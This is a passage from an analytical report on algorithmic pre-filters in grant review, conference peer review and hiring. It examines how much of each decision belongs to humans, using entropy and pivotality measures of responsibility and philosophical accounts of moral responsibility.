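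Winning a grant does not prove that a proposal was among the best. In the 2020 call, proposals moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the peer-review ranking and the ranking after interviews. But the filter's stated purpose is to identify proposals that are unlikely to win funding, and by that standard the experts and the algorithm made a mistake.

If the Foundation funded about 30 of the 546 proposals, the filter would have removed one in 30 of the winners and spared the peer reviewers 16 per cent of the proposals. The experts would not have prevented that loss, because the 30 proposals they rescued all later failed and they missed the one that later won. This is weak evidence about their judgement, because 30 proposals picked at random from the 116 would also have missed the winner about three times in four.

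### The experts' objections

After the test, the Foundation showed the experts the results at a workshop. The experts worried that the models would learn the biases of a small group of people who review proposals year after year. The models are not given applicants' personal details, but the experts asked how anyone could be sure that the models did not detect gender or native language from the writing. Before the test, the Foundation had checked its past decisions for systematic bias and found no evidence of it. It was also trying to enlarge and rotate its group of reviewers.

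The experts also said that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal stopped them from approaching it neutrally. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that experts in this position have an incentive to agree with the algorithm, since they then don't have to justify a different view. The Foundation still decided to keep telling them, because experts who didn't know which proposals were doubtful would have to review every proposal in full, and the scheme would save no work.

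Its main answer was that one of the two possible mistakes is much more serious than the other. An expert who wrongly rescues a weak proposal wastes some of a few peer reviewers' time, but one who wrongly confirms a rejection may lose the Foundation a valuable project. Experts should therefore rescue a proposal whenever they have a reasonable doubt.

A simple calculation shows how much doubt is enough. Let p be the chance that a flagged proposal would win a grant after full review, L the loss from wrongly removing it, and c the cost of reviewing it for nothing. Rescuing the proposal is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

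p > c / (c + L)

If losing a good project is 50 times as bad as a wasted review, experts should rescue any proposal with more than about a 2 per cent chance of success. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 per cent. In the 2022 test, one of the 86 proposals marked for removal (1.2 per cent) won a grant. Removing all 86 would be reasonable at the first ratio but not at the second, although one case is too few to estimate the true rate.

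The Foundation's answer gives experts a good reason to rescue doubtful proposals, but they still have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. A false rejection harms the applicant and the Foundation, and in a live call the expert will never learn that it happened.

Many of the experts also doubted that the filter removed enough proposals to be worth the trouble. They suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening, which they considered cheaper and fair. The Foundation replied that about 30 per cent of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a lottery could fund poor projects.

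### The filter in use

The Foundation began removing proposals in its 2023 call. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* (2025) gives the figures for 2025.

| Call | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (test only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The experts rescued 26 per cent of the flagged proposals in the test, 36 per cent in 2023 and 38 per cent in 2025. The share may have risen because the experts followed the Foundation's advice about doubtful cases, or because the models flagged more borderline proposals. Of the 35 proposals they rescued in 2023, one reached the interviews but did not win a grant. Nobody knows how the 63 removed proposals would have done, because the Foundation no longer sends such proposals to peer review.

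Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the Foundation told Nature that the filter removes proposals with "no chance of being finally selected", but the 2022 test suggests that they have a small chance.

The filter saves a fairly modest amount of work. In 2025, three or four experts reviewed each proposal that passed the filter, so removing 76 proposals saved between 228 and 304 full reviews. But the Foundation also needed 244 expert checks, two for each flagged proposal. The filter reduces the total work only because a check takes much less effort than a review, and such brief checks make it harder for the experts to find merit in an unusual proposal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues themselves call the experts' evaluation superficial.

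They also called it a major concern that applicants could not contest a rejection, and said the Foundation must create a way to do so. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 disclosed the use of the AI model and the two experts to applicants but still ruled out any appeal. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, presented at a conference in July 2025, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) announced plans to make the algorithm's decisions easier to explain and to give the public access to the algorithm. Applicants could then test a draft before submitting it, but they could also learn to imitate the language of past winners.

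The scheme continued in the 2026 call. The funding-listings website fundsforNGOs describes a check by an algorithm and two human evaluators. Under the 2025 rules, applicants whose proposals the filter removed could apply again the following year, but the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) barred applicants rejected at this stage from leading a proposal in the next call. The foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps this rule and still includes a check of each proposal's content, but it does not mention an algorithm.

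The bar applies to the principal investigator at every organisation in a consortium, so one false rejection can keep up to five researchers from leading a proposal the following year. The Foundation also bars researchers with low peer review scores, but their proposals have had three or four full reviews. Because a wrongful removal now does more harm, the Foundation's own reasoning about the unequal harm of different errors implies that the experts should be more willing to rescue doubtful proposals.

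The method may not work for other programmes because it needs several years of similar proposals judged by stable criteria. The "la Caixa" Foundation's innovation programme had too little data of this kind. For HealthCare Research, another of its programmes, the Foundation describes only a check of format and formal requirements before peer review.

### Screening for AI-written papers

In 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, used an algorithm to reject papers because of how they were written. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people that year to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing. The chairs argued that AI-written text shifts the work of checking a paper from its authors to its reviewers.

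According to NeurIPS (2026), the chairs ran all submissions through a detector made by Pangram. The detector splits each paper into passages, estimates the probability that each passage contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75 per cent. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged. A score of 100 per cent means that the detector flagged every passage, not that AI wrote every word.

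With the detector's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2 per cent of the papers scored 100 per cent. The chairs worried that a small amount of AI text could cause the detector to flag a long passage, so they switched to passages of about 100 words, accepting that the detector would miss more AI-written text. The share of papers scoring 100 per cent then fell to about 2 per cent.

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

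| Detector score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare any use | 22 | Rejected |
| 80 to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had followed the rules |

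The chairs rejected a total of 178 of the 969 papers, or 18.4 per cent, and normally allowed no appeal. For another 123 papers, authors could submit a version history showing that they had developed the substance without AI and had checked any AI-edited text.

The detector produced the scores automatically, but the chairs chose the detector, the passage length, the thresholds and the additional evidence. The score alone was enough to reject the first 77 papers, and the chairs' account doesn't mention anyone reading them first. Here the detector seems to have acted much like a hard filter, although the people who set it up published their reasoning under their own names.

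Audits had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one paper at most, even if people had written all 969 without AI. The harder cases are papers whose authors used AI for extensive editing, which the rules did not clearly permit or forbid. The chairs tested 12 uses of AI on text from ten older papers, and the detector flagged none of the permitted ones. But with no errors in only ten attempts, the true error rate for any one kind of editing could still be up to about 26 per cent. A paper fails only if the detector flags a high share of its passages, which protects authors against isolated errors but gives less protection to someone who used AI to edit the whole paper in the same way.

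Some of the rules also made a paper's outcome depend on its authors' other work. A paper with a score of 85 per cent normally qualified for an appeal, but not if one of its authors had another rejected paper. A co-author who had done nothing wrong could therefore lose the right to appeal.

This filter checks whether AI wrote a paper, regardless of its merit, so even a brilliant paper would fail if AI wrote it. Reviewers who read the 178 papers might have wanted to accept some of them, but the chairs would consider a rejection a mistake only if the authors had followed the rules.

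### Reviews without a verdict

AAAI, another large AI conference, took a much more cautious approach for its 2026 meeting. Every paper that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI-written review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave committee members more to read about each paper but contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject. The conference removed no papers on the basis of the AI reviews.

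Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that an AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than $1 each. It used an OpenAI model to examine each paper in five steps, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check the mathematics and could search for related work. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it.

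To test the system, the researchers planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for a model that reviewed each paper in a single step. A committee member who treated a clean AI review as proof that a paper was sound would therefore miss many errors.

Authors and committee members gave 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also said that the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged papers' novelty and significance poorly, and both matter a great deal in reviewers' acceptance decisions.

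In only 13.8 per cent of responses did committee members say that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while in 55.6 per cent they disagreed. These answers suggest that most people kept their own view, but they don't establish how much the AI reviews affected decisions. The survey was voluntary, and the committee's 28,000 members sent in only 1,434 responses about AI reviews. Wilson and colleagues found that people who say they ignored an AI's recommendations may still have followed them. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group of decisions made without one.

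Even a small effect on individual reviewers could reach many papers. If each paper had two human reviewers and 13.8 per cent of reviewers changed their view, about a quarter of the papers would have had at least one such reviewer (1 − 0.862²). A changed view need not lead to a different verdict.

AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* states that people alone are responsible for all decisions. It also describes a second use of AI, which is to summarize the reviews and discussion for senior committee members later in the review process. A summary can influence a decision without recommending anything, because a busy reader may not read the full discussion and will then miss whatever the summary leaves out.

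NeurIPS designed an experiment in 2026 that could provide better evidence. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, to use a language model freely, or to use one with structured guidance. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used. Reviewers and authors must both consent, so the participants may be more open to AI than most. NeurIPS's description of the experiment includes no results. The comparison should show whether AI changes the reviews, but finding out whether it leads conferences to accept better papers would require an independent measure of the papers' quality.

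### Showing the AI's analysis late

Another way to limit the algorithm's influence is to let people judge the proposals first. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test of this approach at a Stanford University funder that supports work on social problems. The funder receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers narrow them to about 15, which subject experts then examine in more depth.

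The organisation built a system in which several AI agents analysed each proposal and its research background. Another agent then compared more than a thousand pairs of proposals and explained which was stronger in each. The system used these results to rank the proposals with the Elo method from chess, in which a win against a highly rated opponent counts for more. The rankings and reports took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process.

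During its 2025–26 funding round, the organisation carried out its normal review and showed the AI reports to key decision-makers only shortly before they settled the shortlist, so they could see what the AI added to views people had already formed. This differs from the "la Caixa" scheme, in which experts know that the algorithm has flagged a proposal before they read it. The organisation's AI reports included points the human reviewers had missed and influenced decisions about borderline proposals. They also helped staff choose subject experts and prepare interview questions.

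Stanford Impact Labs does not say how many decisions changed or whether the changes were improvements. It found that the AI might favour different fields or methods than its human reviewers did, and it could not easily tell whether this was bias or better judgement. People still review every proposal.

The organisation also tested the AI on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. It did about as well as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that eventually received funding. This result is encouraging, but proposals that the human reviewers had left off the shortlist could not win funding. If the AI ranked one of these highly, that counted as a mistake, even if the reviewers had overlooked an excellent project.

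## Is human agency over the outcome only intermittent?

People and software take turns in a pre-filtered decision. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, staff choose the models, the models flag proposals, two experts check the flags, and peer reviewers score the rest. Human agency, or people's power to shape the result through their own decisions, may therefore seem intermittent. That can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

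### Stages, pivotal decisions and attention

Human agency can be intermittent in the sense that people act only at some stages. A description of the procedure is enough to check this, if it includes the people who set the criteria and the cut-off. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, people choose the software, fix the shortlist at 20 and hold the interviews, while the software makes the cut. But AI may also influence a stage that looks human. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI has limited influence on the broad direction of joint work but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users do not always notice. An employer who drafts the selection criteria with a chatbot could easily describe that stage as human.

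The claim can also mean that the human decision is pivotal only in some cases. Whether that is true depends on what the decision is compared with. In 2023, the Foundation's experts rescued 35 of the 98 flagged proposals and confirmed the removal of the other 63. Without any review, all 98 would have been removed, so the review changed 35 outcomes. But either expert could have saved any of the 63, so a different decision would have changed those outcomes too. By that standard, the experts as a pair were pivotal in all 98 cases.

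Finally, intermittent agency can mean that attention lapses over time. Override totals cannot show this, so the evidence would have to come from timed records, such as how long each file stayed open or whether reviewers catch planted mistakes as often late in the day as early on. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators with little left to do cannot take back control when the automation fails. It gives the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples. Lapses also occur without automation. The recruiters in the Monash experiment scored interviews without AI, and their scores still drifted over the working day.

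A manager who reads all 20 files without a lapse in attention still had no part in the stage that removed applicant 412.

### Measuring the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to measure the human share of an outcome. Its example was a weapon that identifies targets for a human operator to approve, but Douer and Meyer designed the measure for any decision that people and automated systems make together.

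The measure uses entropy, which is the standard way to quantify uncertainty in information theory. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser would need, on average, to find out what happened. A fair coin toss takes one question, so its entropy is 1 bit. If 1,000 applicants are equally likely to get a job, each well-chosen question rules out half of those who remain, and the guesser needs about ten. Entropy is lower when one result is much more likely than the others, and zero when the result is certain. The formula is

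H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where Z is the outcome and p(z) is the probability of each possible result. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the algorithm's output and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who has seen that output. The algorithm cannot account for this remaining uncertainty, so Douer and Meyer attribute it to the human. The share is 0 if the algorithm's output always settles the outcome, and 1 if the output reveals nothing about it.

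Douer and Meyer did not apply the formula to hiring or grants, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. If all 1,000 applicants start with the same chance, the uncertainty about who will get the job is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

| How the manager chooses from the ranked shortlist | Uncertainty left after the shortlist | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 20 is equally likely | 4.32 bits | 0.43 |
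| The top-ranked candidate 80% of the time, the others equally often | 1.57 bits | 0.16 |
| Always the top-ranked candidate | 0 bits | 0 |

The manager's share is 0.43, even though the manager sees only 2 per cent of the applicants, because the logarithm gives every halving of the field equal weight. Cutting 1,000 applicants to 500 therefore counts as much as choosing between the last two. A shortlist of 32 would raise the manager's share to one half.

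In the Foundation's 2023 screening, experts removed 63 of 493 proposals before peer review, so the uncertainty about whether a proposal is removed is 0.551 bits per proposal. None of the 395 proposals that the algorithm did not flag were removed, so no uncertainty remains for them. Of the 98 that it did flag, the experts removed 63 and kept 35, which leaves 0.940 bits each, or 0.187 bits averaged over all 493. The human share is therefore 0.187 ÷ 0.551, or about 0.34. The same calculation for 2025 gives 0.33.

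### Predicted, measured and felt shares

The model predicts that the human share falls as the system becomes more accurate than the person, because a sensible person relies on it more. In the weapon example, the share drops below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may make the final decision in every case and still contribute very little.

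Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. In each trial, a student judged whether a rectangle was a sound item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automated aid's verdict. One aid was right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. The researchers varied how much the lengths of sound and defective items overlapped, so that some students could judge about as well as the weaker aid and others about as well as the better one. Each student made 100 decisions with each aid, and only the last 50 counted. The students then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

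| Student's ability | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Less able students with the better aid contributed nearly four times as much as the model predicted, because they overrated their own ability. They did worse than if they had copied the light.

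A second experiment gave 30 less able students two aids that were equally good at telling sound items from defective ones. One weighted missed defects and false alarms the same way the students' own scoring did, and the students' measured share was 43 per cent, against a predicted 12 per cent. The other flagged items so readily that it included 65 per cent of the sound ones. The students relied on it much less, and their share rose to 85 per cent, against a predicted 73 per cent. A reviewer may therefore have more influence when an algorithm is too strict, but only if the reviewer can see the flagged files, which a hard filter would prevent.

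Across the six groups in the two experiments, the average measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the predictions and at 0.94 with the students' ratings. These high correlations show that the groups were in nearly the right order, but they do not reflect the gap between 12 and 46 per cent. The students' sense of their contribution also depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed.

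### What the entropy measure gets wrong

The less able students show a basic problem with the measure. It counts mistakes as contribution. If the Foundation's experts had tossed a coin over each of the 98 flagged proposals, their share would have been about 0.43, higher than the 0.34 they got by reading them.

However, the measure does not count careful agreement. If the experts had studied all 98 proposals and confirmed every flag for good reasons, their share would have been zero, the same as if they had confirmed every flag without opening a file. An organisation that used the measure as a target would reward its reviewers for disagreeing.

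The measure also takes the system's design as given. The person who fixed the shortlist at 20 names limited the manager's share to at most 0.43, and asking for 100 names would have raised that maximum to 0.67. But the formula includes no share for that person or for the people who chose the criteria.

The human share even depends on how one describes the outcome. If the manager is equally likely to choose any of the 20, the human share is 0.43 for who gets the job and 0.50 for whether one particular applicant gets it. Both figures are averages over everyone who might have applied. Once the filter has removed applicant 412, the manager can no longer hire that person, so the manager's share in that rejection is zero.

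The measure also cannot detect lapses of attention. It assumes that the person and the system behave the same way throughout, and Douer and Meyer kept their experiments short so that students would not tire. Suppose the Foundation's experts had read the first 49 flagged proposals, rescued 35 of them, and then confirmed the other 49 without looking. The formula would still give 0.34. Calculating it separately for each half would reveal the change, but an analyst would have to suspect the change already to split the data that way.

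Some of these faults disappear in a later version. Entropy can't be calculated for a single past decision, which has no distribution, so Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two other measures. One compares what the person concluded from all the information with what they would have concluded from the system's information alone and from their own alone. An expert who merely adopts the algorithm's view scores 0, but one whose own reading points to exactly the same conclusion gets some credit, with a score of 0.5.

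The other measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. The best available action scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 for actions with a much lower expected value. A coin toss that rescued a hopeless proposal would score badly. But both measures require information that organisations rarely have, such as what a reviewer would have thought without seeing the flag. Douer and Meyer instead assume that the person combined the information perfectly, but their own students did not.

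### Counting the changes that would make a decision pivotal

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, approach the question through individual cases. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, and the degree is 1. The degree is 0 for anyone whose action was not a cause of the outcome at all.

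This measure gives very different results from the entropy measure when applied to the Foundation's scheme. Removing a proposal requires three models to flag it and two experts to confirm. Any one of the five could have prevented the removal, so each expert has a degree of 1 for each of the 63 removals, however carefully they read the file. If both experts had doubts about a flagged proposal, each has a degree of 1/2 for its rescue, because either one's doubt would have been enough.

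The pivotality measure can also include the designers. Suppose applicant 412 came 25th in the algorithm's ranking and missed the shortlist. The person who set the shortlist's length has a degree of 1 for that omission, because a list of 25 would have included the applicant. The manager, who received the finished list, has a degree of 0.

However, these numbers are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities, and in the Foundation's scheme five participants can each have a degree of 1 for the same removal. The measure therefore cannot show how much of an outcome was due to humans. Douer and Meyer also consider it unsuitable for designing systems, because it measures responsibility for a known set of actions after the event, whereas a designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases. They add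 that people and machines usually do interdependent work, whereas voters are interchangeable.

Chockler and Halpern's separate "degree of blame" accounts for what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, an employer that knows its filter drops the best applicant in one search in ten, but not which one, would have a degree of blame of about 1/10 every time it used the filter.

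In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) also consider what each party could be expected to know, and they criticise methods that put too much blame on whoever contributed most. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so their "blame" is not a moral verdict. It therefore remains an open question whether having little influence excuses anyone.

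### Feeling in control

A manager who chooses among 20 candidates may feel fully in charge. Psychologists study this feeling, called the sense of agency, partly through an effect known as intentional binding. When people deliberately cause an effect, such as sounding a tone by pressing a key, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Researchers often treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

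In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013), students pressed a button that sounded a tone a fifth of a second later. In some blocks of trials they had to press one particular button, and in others they could choose among three or seven. Among the 23 students included in the analysis, binding was strongest with seven buttons and weakest with one. Only the difference between seven and one was statistically significant, and the researchers did not ask the students how much control they felt.

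Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, asked participants to rate their control after they pressed one of up to four arrow keys and an arrow appeared on the screen. Among the 22 people analysed, the average estimate of the delay between the key press and the arrow fell from 432 milliseconds with one option to 407 with four, and ratings of control rose. Extra options made people feel more in control even though the arrow matched the key only half of the time, however many keys they could choose from.

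Automation seems to have the opposite effect. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, participants supervised a simulated flight and changed course when another aircraft blocked their path. Barlas and Obhi cite this experiment as showing that binding weakens as control shifts from people to the autopilot.

The participants in these experiments pressed buttons, which is very different from hiring people. None of the experiments compared a choice among 20 options with a choice among 1,000, or told participants that software had removed the rest. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* notes that researchers still dispute how binding relates to the sense of agency. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* lists as untested the prediction that AI suggestions make people feel less that their decisions are their own. The experiments do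 suggest that a choice can feel free because it offers several options, so a manager's confidence in having made the decision is poor evidence of how much the manager decided.

### Agency through design and oversight

Organisations that use pre-filters can reply that human agency continues while the software is running, because people designed the procedure, they have the authority to intervene, and they decide whether to keep using the tool. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes a similar argument about autopilots and automated content moderation. Pilots can still fly, and moderators still write the rules and review disputed cases, so autonomy shrinks when the system acts but "reasserts itself in design and oversight".

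The argument is strong where people make deliberate design choices. When the NeurIPS chairs shortened the passages that their AI-text detector examined, most papers that had received the maximum score no longer did. Few reviewers could affect so many papers by overriding individual results.

The authority to intervene is harder to assess because it can be real even when nobody uses it. A manager who would open the rejected files if something looked wrong has some control even in months when nothing does. But a hard filter shows the manager nothing about those files that would prompt a check. Similarly, the "la Caixa" Foundation can decide every year whether to run its filter again, but it no longer finds out how the removed proposals would have done.

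These forms of agency also belong mostly to other people. An organisation may control its hiring throughout, while the manager acts only at the last stage. Even those who give the instructions may feel detached from the results. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with artificial agents, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. This finding does not establish whether delegating to software has the same effect.

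The Cosmos Institute concedes that people who receive pre-filtered or pre-scored options only choose among them, and so get less practice working through a problem from the start. This could eventually weaken their oversight too, since a manager who has never read a full pool of applications is poorly placed to say what the filter should look for.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects more fundamentally that people can appear to choose while losing what makes a choice their own. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. To opt is to face a life-changing decision that is hard to reverse, fully aware of the life one is giving up. Picking an item from a ranked list is only selecting an option. People can also drift into a future through inertia or routine, without confronting the decision. In Ji's view, AI systems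 can make drifting look like opting, even when they offer plenty of options, because they have already determined what the options are and how to describe them, for example by reducing merit to a score.

Neither formula accounts for this objection. Lengthening the shortlist from 20 to 100 would raise the manager's entropy share, but the same score would still have selected all 100. A manager who disagreed with what the score rewards would have more candidates to choose from but still might not find the kind they wanted.

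But Ji's argument applies less directly to the manager than to the applicants. Ji is mainly concerned with the people whose lives such decisions affect, and criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the system. Ji gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to. Hiring one person out of 20 rarely transforms a manager's life, so by Ullmann-Margalit's standard the manager was probably not opting even before algorithms arrived. Ji's argument is also conceptual, and Ji accepts that a life someone drifted into may turn out well.

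Drift may describe the employer better than the manager. A company might buy screening software to save time, accept the vendor's default criteria, set the shortlist at 20 because interviews take a day each, and renew the contract every year because nobody has complained. A person approved each step, so formally there was human agency throughout. But if nobody considered which applicants the criteria would exclude, the company did not really decide to exclude them.

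## Who is morally responsible for the result?

Suppose the manager hires applicant 73 from the shortlist of 20. Somebody should be able to answer for that choice, and somebody should perhaps also answer for the fact that nobody considered applicant 412. They may be different people. The entropy measure can't show who either of them is, because it doesn't measure whether it is fair to hold a person to account.

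### What responsibility requires

Philosophers traditionally hold people morally responsible only if they have control over what they do and understand what they are doing. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) traces these two conditions back to Aristotle.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham build on these conditions with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain's job was to keep the ship safe, and his drinking helped cause the wreck. He is morally responsible if he was also able to act differently and had access to the relevant facts. If he drank because of severe clinical anxiety, he may have caused the wreck without being morally responsible for it.

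On their account, being responsible means that others can fairly demand one's reasons. A responsible person isn't always to blame, because the reasons may be good. An employer could therefore owe applicant 412 an explanation even if the filter was sensible and the rejection was an honest mistake.

At least four parties had a part in that rejection. The head of recruitment in the table is the person who set the shortlist at 20.

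| Party | Control over the rejection | What they knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | None once the list arrived, except to ask for more names | That software had removed 980 people |
| Head of recruitment | Chose the criteria and the length of the list | How close the rejected applicants came, and how a sample of them looked to a human reader |
| Employer | Could test, replace or abandon the software | Complaints, pass rates for different groups, and the results of any tests |
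| Vendor | Built the model and set its defaults | How the model worked for other clients, but less about what this job required |

The employer comes closest to meeting every condition, because it chose the tool, had the power to check it and decided how much time its staff had. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be morally responsible. Rubel, Castro and Pham find it plausible, since groups can have reasons for what they do. If they are wrong, the responsibility belongs to the individuals who made the employer's decisions.

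### Choosing from somebody else's list

A manager criticised for hiring applicant 73 might reply, "I could only choose from the people I was given." This defence relies on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes this principle as widely supported.

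Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. He imagined a man who decides to do something for his own reasons. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. If he acted out of terror, we would excuse him. But if he acted on his original decision and the threat did not influence him, we would hold him responsible, even though the threat would have made him do it anyway.

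A critic could object that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to act in a certain way and watches him decide. If Jones is about to decide differently, Black will force the decision he wants, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt held that he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had no effect on his decision.

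Frankfurt noted that a machine could take Black's place. For example, software could be set to delete any name other than applicant 73's that the manager was about to pick. If the manager picks applicant 73 for her experience and the software deletes nothing, the manager is responsible for the choice.

Real pre-filters differ from Black because they intervene. If the manager would have preferred applicant 412, the filter is part of the reason applicant 73 got the job. Frankfurt's replacement for the principle allows for this. He proposed that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. A manager who compared applicant 73 with 19 others and found her the strongest had further reasons for choosing her. The excuse is stronger for the manager who received a padded list of Ana and Dan, and appointed Ana only because Dan was worse.

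*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* replies that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires an alternative. Its author is a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and so shares Frankfurt's broader aim. The manager could have hired any of 19 other people, and so is responsible for the choice whether or not responsibility requires an alternative.

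The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza offer a more direct test with their idea of "guidance control", which Rubel, Castro and Pham summarise. People have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. The manager's choice of applicant 73 passes this test if the manager would have dropped her on learning that she had invented her qualifications.

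The manager did not have guidance control over applicant 412's removal, because even an excellent application could not have influenced a manager who never saw it. Frankfurt's argument doesn't make the manager responsible either. It takes away an excuse for something a person did for their own reasons, but the manager neither removed applicant 412 nor had any reasons for doing so. The head of recruitment did have guidance control over the length of the list, and could have extended it on learning that good candidates were just missing the cut.

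The manager is therefore responsible for preferring applicant 73 to 19 other people, but not for judging her the best of 1,000. A manager who describes her to colleagues as "the best applicant" is claiming to have made a comparison that never took place.

### The duty to ask what the filter removed

The manager's ignorance of applicant 412 is an excuse only if it was reasonable. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when it is the person's own fault. Rubel, Castro and Pham treat people as having access to a fact if they could have learned it under reasonable conditions.

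People at the company could have expected the filter to be wrong about somebody, even though they couldn't have known it was wrong about applicant 412 without opening the file. The manager could have taken a few minutes to ask how many people the filter removed, what criteria it used and whether anyone had ever read a sample of the rejected applications.

An organisation could hardly function if everybody checked everybody else's work, so managers rely on the payroll department without auditing it. Payroll mistakes still get corrected, because an employee whose pay is wrong will complain. False rejections usually go unnoticed unless somebody asks, so people who rely on a filter have more reason to check it.

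A manager who fails to ask is at fault for that. The manager may also share responsibility for the loss of applicant 412, depending partly on what asking would have achieved. If the head of recruitment would have refused to change anything, the manager's silence made no difference. But if one question would have led to a longer list, applicant 412 may have missed out on the job because the manager didn't ask.

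Some users have a better excuse. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a human resources employee who uses software to rate CVs. She has had too little training to know that it is unsuitable for some jobs, her managers strongly encourage her to use it, and she has no time to assess the candidates herself. If an applicant asks for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the tool seemed the fairest and most accurate option she had. Loi and Spielkamp argue that this answer should not satisfy the applicant, but that punishing the employee would not achieve accountability, because management created the conditions in which she worked.

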